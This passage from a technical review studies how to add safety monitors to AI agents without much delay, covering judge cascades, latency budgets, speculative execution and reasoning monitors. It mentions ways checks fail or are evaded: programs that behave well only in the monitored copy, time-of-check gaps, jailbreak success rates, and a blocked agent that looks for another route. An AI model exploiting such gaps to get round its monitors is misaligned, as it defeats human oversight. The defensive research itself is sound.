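The benchmark also measured how soon a monitor could stop an attack. When the text-only version of Llama Guard read the user's instruction, it stopped attacks after 2% to 6% of the time an unguarded run would have taken. When it waited for the robot's plan, it stopped them after 30% to 88% of that time. The earlier check missed slightly fewer attacks (40%, compared with 44%), probably because the danger was already visible in the instruction. An early check would be less useful for the branch deletion, where the danger is in a command the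 agent has not yet written.

### Two judges on one processor

Most of these tests timed judges one at a time, apparently with nothing else running on the machine. *Persona-Execution Separation* ran 50 requests through its rule checks at once and found no slowdown, but each request had its own copy of the checking program. Uber's load test sent up to 50 requests per second to a single cheap judge. Neither test had a cheap judge and a deep judge competing for the same processor, which could happen if the deep judge starts before the cheap one finishes.

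A modest slowdown would cancel the time saved. With Llama Guard 3 as the cheap judge, starting Safety Sentry early saves 0.15 seconds on a flagged action. If sharing a processor made Safety Sentry 10% slower, that saving would disappear. Slowing Llama Guard 3 would be worse because it delays every action. At a flag rate of 8.5%, a 9% slowdown in Llama Guard 3 alone would cancel the average saving. Separate processors would avoid the slowdown but cost more.

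### What sets the latency budget

In interactive use, how long a monitor can take depends on how long people will wait. Interface designers often use three limits that the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen popularised in the 1990s. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within 1 second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds people tend to turn to something else. Uber's limit of 100 milliseconds matches the strictest of these.

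Users of coding agents already wait much longer than that. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median request took 38 seconds, and one in ten took more than 6.4 minutes. The median request involved two tool calls, so checking both with Safety Sentry would add about 3 seconds. A user would probably notice the delay mainly on short requests or when watching each step.

In the same logs, the agent's model spent a median of 4.9 seconds writing each step, and the tools then ran for a median of 0.1 seconds. A deep check would therefore usually take longer than the tool call it reviews. If the agent could write its next step during the check, Safety Sentry would finish by the time the agent was done writing in at least half of the steps, provided that the next step did not need the result of the action on hold.

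Some platforms set a fixed limit on how long an agent waits for a monitor. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents, lets customers connect an outside monitor that receives each proposed tool call. As of June 2026, Microsoft's developer guide requires the monitor to reply in less than 1,000 milliseconds, and the tool runs if no reply arrives. Administrators can choose to block the request instead, according to Microsoft's setup guide. In February 2026, that guide still described the feature as a preview not meant for production use. In July 2026, the documentation of Pangea, a security company whose monitor connects to Copilot Studio, gave the same limit and choice.

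That one second has to cover the network as well as the judging. Safety Sentry would be too slow on the hardware in its test, and an early start would not help, because the monitor receives the action only once it is complete. But an early start could bring a slightly faster judge within the limit. Suppose Llama Guard 3 takes 0.15 seconds and a deep judge takes 0.9, as TS-Guard does. A cascade would take 1.05 seconds and miss the limit. With an early start, the verdict would be ready after 0.9 seconds, leaving 0.1 seconds for the network.

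An agent that works overnight can wait far longer. The longest 1% of sessions in the coding logs had at least 1,438 tool calls. Adding a 5.6-second check to every call would lengthen a session with 1,438 calls by about 2.2 hours, which may be acceptable if nobody needs the results until morning. Running Llama Guard 3 beside the deep judge instead of before it would save less than 4 minutes over the whole session.

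### Averages and slow checks

A judge can meet its latency budget on average and still exceed it often. Suppose a judge takes 0.5 seconds for 95% of checks and 5 seconds for the rest. Its mean is about 0.73 seconds, well under Copilot Studio's limit, but one action in 20 would reach the limit without a verdict. The budget should therefore apply to tail latency, such as the time within which 99% of checks finish.

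Most studies of deep judges don't report percentiles. *SAFETY SENTRY* gives only averages for its timing test, and *Agent-Sentry*, *StepGuard* and the robot benchmark also report average running times. *DreamGuard* (2026) defines latency as the mean time per call. Percentiles are available for several of the rule checks and for Uber's classifier, but these are the judges least likely to exceed a time limit.

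Other measurements suggest that a language model's slowest calls can take many times as long as its typical call. When He and colleagues timed the models that write plans for their airline agent, GPT-5.4-mini took a median of 0.53 seconds per turn, but the slowest 1% of turns took at least 7.95 seconds, 15 times as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was about three. A judge's slowest calls may be closer to its median, because judging is a different task from planning and failed plans lead to retries.

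The coding logs contain a more direct sign of slow checks. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the full duration of each tool call with the time the tool itself ran. The median gap was 0.13 seconds, but in the slowest 1% of calls it was at least 10 seconds. They suspect that human or automatic approval causes the long delays, though they cannot separate approval from other overhead in the logs.

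### A budget for 200 steps

At the speed measured in *SAFETY SENTRY*, an agent takes 750 seconds (12.5 minutes) to complete 200 steps, not counting the time its tools run. If the designer allows checking to add 10%, it can add 75 seconds in total, an average of 0.375 seconds per step.

The table shows how much delay each arrangement would add, based on the measured running times. The rule check is the one He and Yu tested. The figures for the cascade and the early start are based on the assumptions that the cheap judge flags 17 of the 200 actions, the rate for harmless calls in Claude Code, and that the two judges do not slow each other down.

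| Arrangement | Time added | Share of the agent's own time |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check on every step | 2.5 s | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 on every step | 30 s | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3, then Safety Sentry if flagged | 57 s | 8% |
| Both judges start together, Safety Sentry's verdict used if flagged | 54 s | 7% |
| Safety Sentry on every step | 314 s | 42% |

The cascade fits the time budget, and the early start saves less than 3 seconds over the whole task. With the early start, the cheap judge could flag about 16% of actions, instead of 14%, before the budget ran out. A deep review of every step would exceed the budget four times over unless the agent could work during most of the checks.

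A single slow check could also push the delay over the limit. If one of the 17 deep checks took 15 times as long as usual, as in the planning test with GPT-5.4-mini, the cascade would add 79 seconds instead of 57. The early start would reduce that only to 76 seconds, which is still over the limit. If 1% of deep checks were that slow, about one task in six would have at least one.

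## Experiments on computer systems that ran security checks in parallel

Letting an agent keep working during a check can save far more time than starting two judges at the same time. Computer engineers have used the same idea for decades, first to keep processors busy and later to reduce the delay from security checks. Their experiments timed whole working systems, unlike the research on AI judges.

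### How processors run ahead

A processor works on many instructions at once. It often reaches a branch, a point where the program can take one of two paths, before it has the data that decides between them. Fetching that data from main memory can take as long as hundreds of simple instructions, so the processor does not wait. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It predicts which path the program will take, mainly from what happened at the same branch before.
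2. It runs the instructions on that path.
3. It holds their results in a buffer, so they do not yet count as part of the program's state.
4. When the data arrives, it commits the results if the prediction was right. Otherwise it discards them and starts on the other path.

Wrong predictions waste a lot of work. In *Pipeline Gating* (1998), Manne, Klauser and Grunwald simulated a processor that could issue four instructions at a time, using several prediction methods. For every 100 instructions whose results the processor kept, it fetched another 16 to 105 that it had to throw away.

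They proposed limiting this waste with a confidence estimate of how likely each prediction is to be right. When too many doubtful predictions are unresolved at once, the processor stops fetching instructions until it has resolved some of them. Jiménez reported in 2009 that this method removed 22% of the extra work with the confidence estimators available until then.

A later variant, selective throttling, slows the processor by an amount that depends on the confidence in each guess. It saved 14% of the energy in a processor with a 22-stage pipeline and 16% in one with 42 stages, where more instructions enter before the processor detects a wrong guess. The product of energy and running time, which also accounts for lost speed, fell by 10% and 13%.

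Stopping early work can also slow a program down and even increase its energy use, because instructions on the wrong path sometimes fetch data that the program needs soon afterwards. A cancelled deep check might likewise leave its prompt in the provider's cache for the next check, but only if it ran long enough for the model to begin its response.

When processors work ahead, they start on the outcome they predict is more likely. Starting the expensive monitor early for every action means preparing for the less likely outcome, because the cheap monitor rarely flags an action for further review. Estimating how often it flags each kind of action helps determine when to start the expensive monitor early, much as a processor's confidence estimate helps determine when to work ahead.

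Letting the agent continue during a check is closer to what processors do, because it assumes the judge will allow the action. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, work that assumed the reviewer's approval would have been wasted about 1% of the time.

### Predicting which check a program will need

A program must send the operating system a request, called a system call, to do anything beyond its own memory, such as opening a file or sending data over a network. A sandbox can intercept and check each call, but the program waits during the check.

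Oyama, Onoue and Yonezawa (2005), in *Speculative security checks in sandboxing systems*, tried to start checking a program's system calls before the program made them. Their sandbox predicted the next calls from profiles of the program's past runs and ran the corresponding checks while the program was still working. If the prediction is right, the check can be finished by the time the program makes the call. Otherwise, the sandbox has to run another check. They built the system on Linux and gave it a preliminary evaluation.

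A harness could do the same for commands that an agent repeats, such as running a project's tests after each edit. The method works less well for the branch deletion, because a verdict on a slightly different pattern of branch names would be useless.

### Speck: checking behind a running program

In *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware* (2008), Nightingale, Peek and colleagues built Speck, a system that lets a program continue past the point of a security check while the check runs in parallel. They wanted to make thorough checks practical, since some slow a program by a factor of ten or more. Running such a check in parallel is easy, but detecting an attack after the damage is done is of little use. Speck therefore had to be able to undo or hold back everything the program did before the check finished.

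Speck runs the original program on one processor core without any checks. It divides the run into epochs and copies the running program at the start of each one. The copy repeats the epoch on another core with the security check built in. Because Speck starts a new copy for each epoch, several checks can run at once.

The copy has to follow the same path as the original, or it might miss an attack. Speck makes this possible by replay. It logs the result of every system call the original makes and gives the copy the logged result instead of making most of those calls again. For example, if the original reads the clock, the copy receives the same time, even though it makes the call later.

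Epochs of 25 to 50 milliseconds worked best. With shorter ones, making the copies takes up too much of the time Speck saves. With longer ones, fewer checks can overlap, and the program is more likely to reach a call where it has to wait. A similar tradeoff would apply to a harness that checked an agent's actions in batches.

The original program can change files and send messages to other programs while its checks are still running. Speck keeps an undo log for each file or program affected, and the same log covers anything that depends on the unchecked work. Speck buffers output to the screen or the network until the relevant checks pass. If the program attempts something that Speck can neither undo nor buffer, the program has to wait.

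When a check fails, Speck restores everything that depended on the compromised program and terminates the program itself. Nightingale and colleagues also considered rewinding the program, but an ordinary check that found an attack would probably have ended it anyway. AI agents do need to be rewound. A blocked agent in Claude Code, for example, normally carries on and looks for another way, so a harness that had let it run ahead of the check would need to restore its conversation as well as its files.

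Much of Speck's gain comes from running checks in parallel with each other. Suppose a program has ten parts that take 1 second each, and checking each part takes 4 seconds. If the program stops for each check, the run takes 50 seconds. If the program runs ahead but only one check runs at a time, the last check finishes after 41 seconds. If each check starts as soon as its part is done, the last finishes after 14 seconds, with up to four checks running at once. All three cases involve the same amount of checking, and none of it is wasted as long as every check passes.

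### Speck's results for three kinds of check

The researchers tested Speck with three checks. The first searched a video player's memory for a piece of sensitive data each time the player wrote to memory. The second scanned files for viruses during a benchmark that imitates a mail server. The third was taint tracking, which marks data from outside the program, follows it as the program copies it, and raises an alarm if that data is about to control which instruction the program runs next.

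The table compares Speck with the ordinary way of running the same check, in which the program stops and waits for the result. The last two columns compare it with a program that runs without any check. The speeds with Speck are upper limits taken from the scales of the paper's graphs.

| Check | Speed-up, 4 cores | Speed-up, 8 cores | Speed with Speck, 8 cores | Speed with no check, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
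| Sensitive data | 4× | 7.5× | below 40 frames/s | 175 frames/s |
| Virus scan | 3.3× | 2.8× | below 10,000 transactions/s | 53,078 transactions/s |
| Taint tracking | 1.6× | 2× | below 10 frames/s | 175 frames/s |

Speck greatly reduced the slowdown from the checks, but even on eight cores, the checked programs ran at less than a quarter of their normal speed. The improvement was still useful for the sensitive-data check, because the video could play in real time only with Speck.

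The eight-core runs also left out the part of the system that undoes and holds back work, because it did not run on that machine's version of Linux. On the four-core machine, the researchers ran every test with and without this part and confirmed that it added little overhead, which earlier work had put at a few per cent or less. The eight-core results therefore show how well the checks run in parallel, but they don't come from a complete, safe system.

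The sensitive-data check sped up the most because each search is independent of the others. Virus scans are also independent, but on the eight-core machine their speed rose with two cores, fell with four, rose with five and fell again with seven and eight. Nightingale and colleagues suspected that the cores were competing for a shared connection to memory.

Taint tracking gained the least because each check depends on the results of all the earlier ones. The researchers had the copies translate the program's instructions into lists of operations in parallel, then had a single core process the lists in order. At first, processing the lists took longer than ordinary taint tracking. Removing entries that later ones had made irrelevant shortened the lists to about a sixth of their length and made the method worthwhile.

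Like the search for sensitive data, an AI judge that decides from the agent's record without using earlier verdicts can check several actions at once. A judge that needs earlier verdicts, such as whether a web page contained hidden instructions, has to wait for them and would gain less from running in parallel.

### Checking the program that actually runs

Speck checks a copy of the program, which a malicious program could exploit. Jana, Porter and Shmatikov pointed out in *TxBox* (2011) that a program can detect the tool Speck uses to insert its checks. The program could then behave well in the copy but not in the original.

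TxBox runs only one copy of the program, inside a transaction. The operating system keeps the program's changes in private versions of its files, and other programs can read them only if TxBox commits the transaction. A virus scanner can run at the same time, and if it finds a virus, TxBox discards the changes.

In the mail-server benchmark, TxBox with four scanning threads was 2.3 times as fast as an ordinary scanner that makes the program wait. It did worse when there was little work to run in parallel. Compressing a 4-megabyte file took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 with the ordinary scanner, because tracking the changes took more time than the parallel scanning saved. For a 400-megabyte file, both took 3.72 seconds.

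Harnesses can avoid Speck's gap fairly easily, because the judge reads a command and doesn't have to run it. The harness only has to release the same command that the judge read. The gap returns if the agent can edit a script after the judge has approved the command that runs it.

### HerQules: waiting only at system calls

Programs often change their own memory thousands of times between system calls, and most of those changes affect nothing outside the program. *HerQules* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) therefore makes a program wait for security checks only at system calls. The program sends a running log of important events to a separate verifier program, which checks it while the first program continues. When the first program makes a system call, the operating system pauses it until the verifier has caught up and found no violation.

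The program reports each risky step before taking it, to a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Evidence of an attack therefore reaches the verifier even if the attackers then take over the program, because they cannot erase what it has already sent. An agent's harness can provide the same protection by recording each proposed action somewhere the agent cannot write.

HerQules also needs a default response to timeouts. Before each system call, the program sends a message marking the end of the entries the verifier has to read. If that message does not arrive within a set time, the operating system can treat this as a violation and stop the program. The prototype built with a programmable chip also numbers its messages so that the verifier can detect if one is lost.

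Chen and colleagues tested HerQules with a check that detects when an attacker has redirected a program to the wrong code. Sending the log through a message queue that operating systems already provide slowed programs to 39% of their normal speed. Sending it through the programmable chip slowed them to 62%. With a software model of a new processor instruction, they ran at 87%, an overhead of 14.4%. This last result only estimates what the proposed hardware would achieve, because the software model cannot stop a program from altering the log.

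The 14.4% figure is for a faster version of the check, which let through 30 of the 954 test attacks that worked on an unprotected program. A more thorough version stopped all of them but ran at 55% of normal speed on the standard benchmarks. The attack test measured the quality of the check more than the value of the pause, because the researchers had to switch off the pause for one system call that the attacks used to signal success.

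Sending the log would add little delay for an AI agent, because an agent takes only one step every few seconds, while HerQules has to deliver as many as 53,000 messages per second. Almost all of the agent's delay comes from the judge.

### Holding back output that cannot be recalled

Speck and HerQules both let a program's internal work run ahead of a security check, but they hold any output that cannot be undone until the check finishes. This limits the harm from a slow check. An attack can act freely inside the program for a few milliseconds, but its effects cannot leave the program during that time.

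TxBox makes an exception when the program tries to send something to the outside. It first checks what the program has done so far against its policy, and if it finds no violation, it can release the output and let the program continue. If the program breaks the policy later, TxBox can restore the local files but cannot take back what the program sent. Jana and colleagues argue that no sandbox can do better, because the evidence may still be incomplete when the program asks to communicate.

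If a harness holds back an agent's request to a server, the agent may not get far without the answer. Speck can buffer outgoing messages, but this only helps when the program doesn't need a reply. Most of an agent's tool calls return a result. While a deletion is held, the agent can continue by assuming that it will succeed, but it cannot do the same with a web search because it cannot guess what the search will find.

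Web searches and other read-only requests can also count as output, because a request that changes nothing on a server can still carry a password in its address. Chen and colleagues similarly exclude rules about secrecy from HerQules because a program running ahead of its checks could leak data before the verifier stops it. A harness that lets an agent read ahead of its checks should therefore hold requests to outside servers, or at least those that could contain private data.

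The Spectre flaws in processors can let an attacker infer secret data from traces left by work on a wrongly predicted path, even after the processor has discarded the results. *Okapi* (2023) describes the software barriers against such attacks as slow and proposes a hardware limit that lets the processor access a page of memory while running ahead only if the current program, or part of a program, has already used that page in normal operation. A harness could similarly let an agent read ahead only in files that it has already opened with approval. It would also have to remove discarded results from the agent's conversation, since the agent could otherwise repeat them later.

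### Starting duplicate work after a short delay

Google uses another kind of early start in its data centres, where many servers hold copies of the same data. A server that usually answers in milliseconds occasionally takes much longer, for example because another job is using its disk. With a hedged request, the system sends a request to one server, then to a second only if the first is late. It uses whichever answer arrives first and cancels the other request.

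Waiting before sending the second request keeps the extra work small. If the system waits until the first request has taken longer than 95% of requests normally do, it sends about 5% more requests. Google tested hedging on BigTable, its distributed storage system, by reading 1,000 values spread over 100 servers. Without hedging, the slowest one in 1,000 of these reads took at least 1,800 milliseconds. Sending a second request after 10 milliseconds reduced this to 74 milliseconds and increased the number of requests by only 2%.

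With tied requests, a client sends the same request to two servers, and each copy identifies the other server. The server that starts first sends the other a message to cancel its copy. The client sends the second copy after a short delay, because two idle servers would otherwise both start before either could cancel the other. In a test on a mostly idle cluster with a 1-millisecond delay, the median read time fell from 19 to 16 milliseconds, and the 99.9th-percentile time fell from 98 to 61 milliseconds. Tied requests added less than 1% to the disks' work.

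A harness could hedge against delays from the cheap judge by starting the deep judge only when the cheap verdict is late. Suppose the cheap judge takes 0.3 seconds for 95% of actions and 5 seconds for the rest, while the deep judge always takes 4 seconds. If the cheap judge has not answered after 0.4 seconds, the harness starts the deep judge, which answers at 4.4 seconds. An action that the cheap judge takes 5 seconds to flag would wait 9 seconds in a cascade, but 4.4 seconds with the hedge if the deep judge allows it.

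At a flag rate of 8.5%, and assuming the deep judge allows nearly everything, this hedge saves an average of 0.047 seconds per action, compared with 0.091 seconds for starting the deep judge immediately on every action. The hedge therefore keeps about half of the saving but starts only one-twentieth as many deep runs that the cascade would have skipped. This is a large advantage if a cancelled run uses nearly as much compute as a complete one.

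A hedged request at Google goes to two servers that hold the same data, so either answer will do, but a cheap judge and a deep judge may disagree. A cascade blocks an action only if both judges flag it, so a harness that runs them in parallel can release the action as soon as either judge allows it and still reach the same result. If the deep judge flags the action first, the harness has to wait for the cheap judge's verdict, unless the designer lets the deep judge block actions alone.

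Even two copies of the same deep judge can disagree, because a language model's reasoning may vary from run to run. Using the first answer also favours the run with the shorter reasoning, which may be less careful. Hedging does not help when the request itself causes the delay, such as when the judge has to read a very long record.

### Differences between these checks and AI judges

Some of the differences favour AI agents. Speck needed many cores because its checks took far longer than the work they covered. Ordinary taint tracking, for example, made a program about 18 times slower. Safety Sentry took less than half as long as the agent's step, so a single judge could keep up with an agent that never stopped. A check by a frontier model would probably take slightly longer than a typical step, so two checks would sometimes have to run at once.

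The harness also doesn't need to rerun the agent to check it, because the judge can read the recorded actions. But the harness cannot record or replay everything outside the agent. Suppose the judge approves a command to delete all branches that match a pattern, when five old branches match. If a colleague then creates a sixth matching branch, the same command will also delete that branch, which the judge never considered. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. TxBox avoids it for local files by checking the pending changes themselves. A harness could turn the pattern into a fixed list of branches before the check, then allow only those branches to be deleted.

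The most serious difference from AI monitors is that most of the checks in these experiments are deterministic, meaning they always return the same verdict for the same input. Speck could therefore guarantee that a parallel check would be as safe as a sequential one, provided that the program's copy followed the same path as the original. HerQules raised no false alarms on 48 benchmark programs, and the violations it reported in two of them were real bugs.

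An AI judge offers no such guarantee. It may give different verdicts on the same command, and starting it early may change what it reads, for example if the agent has not finished writing. Holding back the output ensures that the verdict comes first, but the verdict may still be wrong. To show that an early start is as safe as a cascade, a developer would have to run both many times on the same actions and compare their rates of misses and false alarms.

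## Experiments on AI models and agents that work ahead of a check

Several recent systems let an AI agent continue past a slow step and keep the early work only if it proves valid, as Speck did for ordinary programs. In most of them, the slow step is a tool call or a large model's answer, not a safety check, but they still have to guess the outcome, isolate the early work and undo it if the guess was wrong.

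### Guessing the next step

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) pairs a slow, authoritative component, the Actor, with a fast one, the Speculator. The Actor can be a strong model, an outside service or a human. While the Actor works on a step, the Speculator guesses its answer, and the system starts the next call that each guess would lead to. If the real answer leads to a call that is already running, the agent waits only for the rest of that call. Otherwise the system discards the early calls and continues as usual.

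In a chess test, GPT-5 played both sides with high reasoning effort. While one player was thinking, the same model with low effort guessed three likely moves, and the other player began analysing its reply to each. Over five runs of 30 steps, one of the three guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and play took 19.5% less time. A right guess saved little time if the next position was easy to analyse.

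For two other tasks, the main result was how accurate the guesses were. In a simulated online shop, the Speculator guessed what the customer would ask next and which calls the answer would need. It got 22% to 38% of the calls right. Small models made these guesses in 2 to 3 seconds, while a customer takes about 30 seconds to type a message. On questions that need several Wikipedia searches, the Speculator correctly predicted the next call up to 46% of the time when allowed three guesses.

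A deep judge should be much easier to predict, because it has only two answers and usually allows the action. But guessing its verdict wrongly could matter more than guessing a chess move wrongly, which only wastes some computing. The agent would have built further work on an action that the judge would block.

### The cost of guessing

Ye and colleagues also worked out how much time their method should save over a long task. Let p be the probability that at least one guess is right, α the number of calls per second that the Speculator can complete, and β the number that the Actor can complete. If running times vary randomly and independently, the expected share of time saved is:

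p/(1 + p) × α/(α + β)

The time saved can never exceed 50%. After a correct guess, the basic method waits for the early call to finish before it guesses again, so it can speed up at most every other step. At the accuracy measured in chess, the formula gives a maximum of 35%, well above the 19.5% the researchers observed.

A second formula gives the extra tokens, as a share of normal use, when the system starts k different calls at each guess:

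k − (k + α/(α + β)) × p/(1 + p)

For example, if the Speculator is ten times as fast as the Actor, makes one guess at a time and is right half the time, then by these formulas the agent finishes in 30% less time and uses 36% more tokens. The paper also analyses a version that keeps guessing several steps ahead. With the same speeds and accuracy, it would save 45% of the time but use about 275% more tokens, because a long chain of guesses can build up before the real answer shows that the first one was wrong.

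Confidence estimates reduced this waste. In chess, the researchers had a predictor estimate each guess's chance of being right and continued only with guesses above 50%. This used fewer extra tokens than always following one, two or three guesses, and it saved more time than always following one or two. The rule for choosing guesses resembles Fareed's rule for starting work early.

One experiment applied the fast model's decisions before the slow model had finished its own. The models tuned a Linux setting that controls how long a program runs before the processor switches to another. The slow model took 10 to 15 seconds per decision, and the fast model adjusted the setting every second in the meantime. Together they found the best setting in about 13 seconds at a cost of 0.17 cents, while the slow model alone took about 200 seconds and cost 2.18 cents. The fast model alone settled on a worse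 setting.

Acting first was safe in that experiment because each new setting replaced the last one completely, and a bad setting only slowed the machine for a while. Ye and colleagues would not let a system act first when deleting records or placing orders unless it can test the action in a copy, restore a snapshot or repair the damage, for example with a refund.

### Running tools early in isolated copies

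Coding agents often wait for tools such as compilers and test suites. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,921 recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found that 17% of tool calls accounted for 97% of tool time. A system could therefore guess most calls correctly and still save almost no time. The AOSpec system concentrates on the slow calls and makes two kinds of guess.

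AOSpec lets an agent work ahead while a tool is still running. A small model drafts up to five possible tool outputs, and the agent's own model continues from each of them. When the tool finishes, AOSpec keeps only the continuation whose draft exactly matches the real output. It chooses which outputs to draft by multiplying the probability of each by the tool time it would hide, meaning the time that would overlap with the agent's work. In a test on two agents, this hid 60.5 seconds of tool time per run, compared with 47.6 seconds when AOSpec considered probability alone.

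The second kind of guess is about a slow action the agent has not yet requested. AOSpec runs up to eight such actions in forks (separate copies of the sandbox). It commits a fork's result only if the agent later requests exactly that action and the committed files are in the same state as when the fork started. Otherwise it discards the fork and runs the action normally.

Comparing states lets AOSpec predict actions further ahead. Earlier methods had to predict every action in between, and their accuracy fell from 20.9% for one step to 2.4% for three. AOSpec can ignore the steps in between as long as they leave the files unchanged. If any of them changes a file, AOSpec discards the fork, even when the change has nothing to do with the predicted action.

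AOSpec reduced total running time by 11.8% when the agent's model took 20 milliseconds per token and by 32.5% when it took 1 millisecond. The best competing method reduced it by 4.3% and 12.2%. A faster model generates text in less time, so tools account for more of the total. The Codex models in *TraceLab* took about 14 milliseconds per token, which suggests a reduction near the lower end of AOSpec's range for agents at that speed. The researchers replayed recorded runs rather than running live agents, to test every method on the same actions.

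AOSpec shortened the slowest runs the most. At 10 milliseconds per token, it cut the median run from 229 to 204 seconds and the 99th percentile from 7,780 to 4,449 seconds. Starting two judges at the same time would shorten the slowest runs far less.

*TomasuLLM* is more selective about what it discards. It records which files a command read and which versions they were, so an unrelated edit does not invalidate the result. Before it commits an early result, it checks four things:

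1. The agent has now requested the same action.
2. Everything the command read is still current.
3. The recorded output is complete and does not depend on things like the time of day.
4. The system can still apply the command's changes to the real files.

If a check fails, TomasuLLM discards the copy and runs the command again in the normal order. It also predicts each command's output so that it can guess further ahead, but it never shows the agent a predicted output as if it were real.

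TomasuLLM was 1.31 times as fast as the same agent without early work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 1.35 times as fast on 28 Terminal-Bench tasks. On 18 very long programming tasks, it reached the same point 1.27 times as fast on average. Simply running the next read-only call early gave a speedup of 1.16 times. Speedups on individual tasks ranged from 1.03 to 2.07 times, depending mainly on how much of each task's time went to tools.

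TomasuLLM used almost as much graphics-processor time for guessing as the agent used for its own work, and it raised the sandboxes' processor time by 56%. In total, it used about 2.1 seconds of extra computing for each second it saved. It committed 42% of its guesses, and the paper estimates that it would stop saving time if that share fell to about 20%.

| System | What it keeps | What it does not run early | Time saved |
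|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative Actions | Early calls that match the agent's real next call | Effects that it cannot undo or repair | 19.5% in chess |
| AOSpec | Actions that match the request and started from the current files; outputs predicted exactly | Effects outside the file system or that it cannot isolate | 11.8–32.5% |
| TomasuLLM | Results that pass all four checks | Predicted edits, service restarts, final submissions and network calls that could change something outside | About 21–26% |

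None of these systems would run the remote branch deletion early, because an isolated copy of the agent's files cannot contain a change on another machine. The agent could do other work in an isolated copy while the harness holds the deletion, but in TomasuLLM, preparing and committing a copy typically takes 1 to 3 seconds, or 8 to 12 if the command needs its own copy of the data. That would rarely be worthwhile to hide a 1.57-second check by Safety Sentry. It might be worthwhile for a frontier judge that takes 5.6 seconds, if the faster kind of copy is enough.

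These systems decide what to run early based on a call's technical effects. *ALRPHFS* (2025), a defence for agents, has a model sort actions by danger. Its instructions tell the judge to check any action that could cause immediate, serious or irreversible damage before it runs. Other actions can run immediately, and the check follows. If the model puts a destructive action in the second group, the judge can veto it only after it has started.

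### Monitors that read while the model writes

A monitor can also run while the model is still reasoning, before there is any action to check. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that reads a model's reasoning one step at a time as the model continues writing. It sends each new step, with the original problem and all earlier steps, to a second language model. If the second model finds an error, the monitor interrupts the first model.

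The monitor looks for six kinds of fault, including misreading the task, faulty logic, drifting from the goal and repeating steps without making progress. On 600 flawed chains of reasoning, it found the first bad step 92% of the time. The best competing method, a model trained to score steps in mathematical reasoning, found it 74.33% of the time. The monitor wrongly flagged 2.07% of correct chains in one test set and 5.75% in another. Faulty logic was the hardest to catch, at 77%.

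A detailed list of the six faults greatly improved some of the judges. With Gemini 3 Flash, the same monitor found the first bad step 59% of the time without the list and 92% with it. With GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 73% to about 90%.

The researchers also ran the monitor during attacks. One attack plants misleading examples in the prompt to push the model towards a wrong answer. It succeeded 89% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 without the monitor and 0.5% with it. Another attack traps a model in a loop, and the monitor cut the average running time from more than 428 seconds to less than 4.

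The delay added by the monitor is harder to determine. With the monitor, total running time was 0.86 times its normal length on ordinary school mathematics problems and 1.04 times under the misleading-examples attack. Both figures can include runs that the monitor cut short, so they don't measure how long the checking takes.

With an agent, this design would leave only the last step to check once the agent had finished writing the command. It would use a lot of compute, since each step requires a new call that reads the whole chain so far. A harness can use it only if the provider reveals the model's full reasoning, and some providers return just a summary. The monitor checks for errors in reasoning rather than bad intentions, so a logical plan to delete a colleague's branches could pass.

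*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) presents a way to monitor a model with much less compute as it generates text. Many recent models include a small extra layer that predicts the next few tokens so that the main model can verify them together, a technique known as speculative decoding. The researchers reuse this layer as a classifier by feeding it one or more specially trained inputs after the text and reading a yes-or-no answer from the result. Training adjusts only about 16,000 to 20,000 parameters for each task and leaves the model itself unchanged.

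The table shows the accuracy of the simplest version, with one trained input, on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. MultiMax is a classifier that uses more compute and scores every token in the text separately. GPT-5.4-mini is a separate language model that was given only instructions and was not trained for the tasks. Half of the examples in each task are positive, so random guessing would score about 50%.

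| Task | Speculative Probing | MultiMax | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request contradicts the system's instructions | 91.3% | 93.5% | 80.3% |
| Reasoning repeats itself without progress | 90.5% | 89.5% | 51.5% |
| Reasoning explores several possibilities | 85.0% | 81.5% | 53.0% |
| Prompt is unsafe | 76.2% | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Llama Guard 3 scored 67.3% on unsafe prompts, even though it is a complete model that processes the text itself. Speculative Probing instead reuses computation the main model has already done. By Zhang and colleagues' operation count, this adds negligible computation, and each further classifier adds less than 1%. The actual delay would depend on the software that runs the model.

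An accuracy of 76% is too low for a judge that decides alone, but it could be enough for deciding when to start the deep judge early. If the ordinary cascade still made the decision, a false alarm from the classifier would waste one deep run, and a miss would only mean that the deep judge started at its usual time. The harness would need access to the agent model's internal layers, which a company that rents its model from another provider normally does not have.

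### Checking safety and quality in one pass

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety check to an existing system in which a small model drafts text for a large one. The large model reads each drafted segment and scores its quality from 0 to 9. A small classifier then reads the large model's internal state at the end of the segment and estimates whether the text is safe. Both scores come from the same pass, so the safety check does not require another one.

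If a segment looks unsafe, SafeSpec removes it and inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful. The small model then writes 20 alternatives, and SafeSpec keeps the one with the highest safety score. If a segment is safe but poorly written, the large model rewrites it.

The researchers tested SafeSpec with seven kinds of jailbreak. On Qwen3-32B, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time without a defence, 22% with the best competing defence and 7% with SafeSpec. SafeSpec refused 10% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1% without a defence and 42% with that competing defence.

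On ordinary mathematics and science questions, the small and large models together were 2.14 times as fast as the large model alone. Adding SafeSpec reduced this to 2.06 times, so the check increased running time by about 4%. These tests used harmless questions, where SafeSpec rarely had to write 20 alternatives, so an agent under attack would be slower.

The classifier made many mistakes, and the system worked well only because it could retry. When the researchers had it end the reply at the first segment flagged as unsafe, attacks succeeded 1% of the time, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 73%. Removing the segment and trying again corrected most of these false alarms. A harness can likewise discard a drafted command and try again. Once the command has run, a retry cannot undo its effects, so the same classifier would need to be much more accurate.

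### Simulating the agent's next moves

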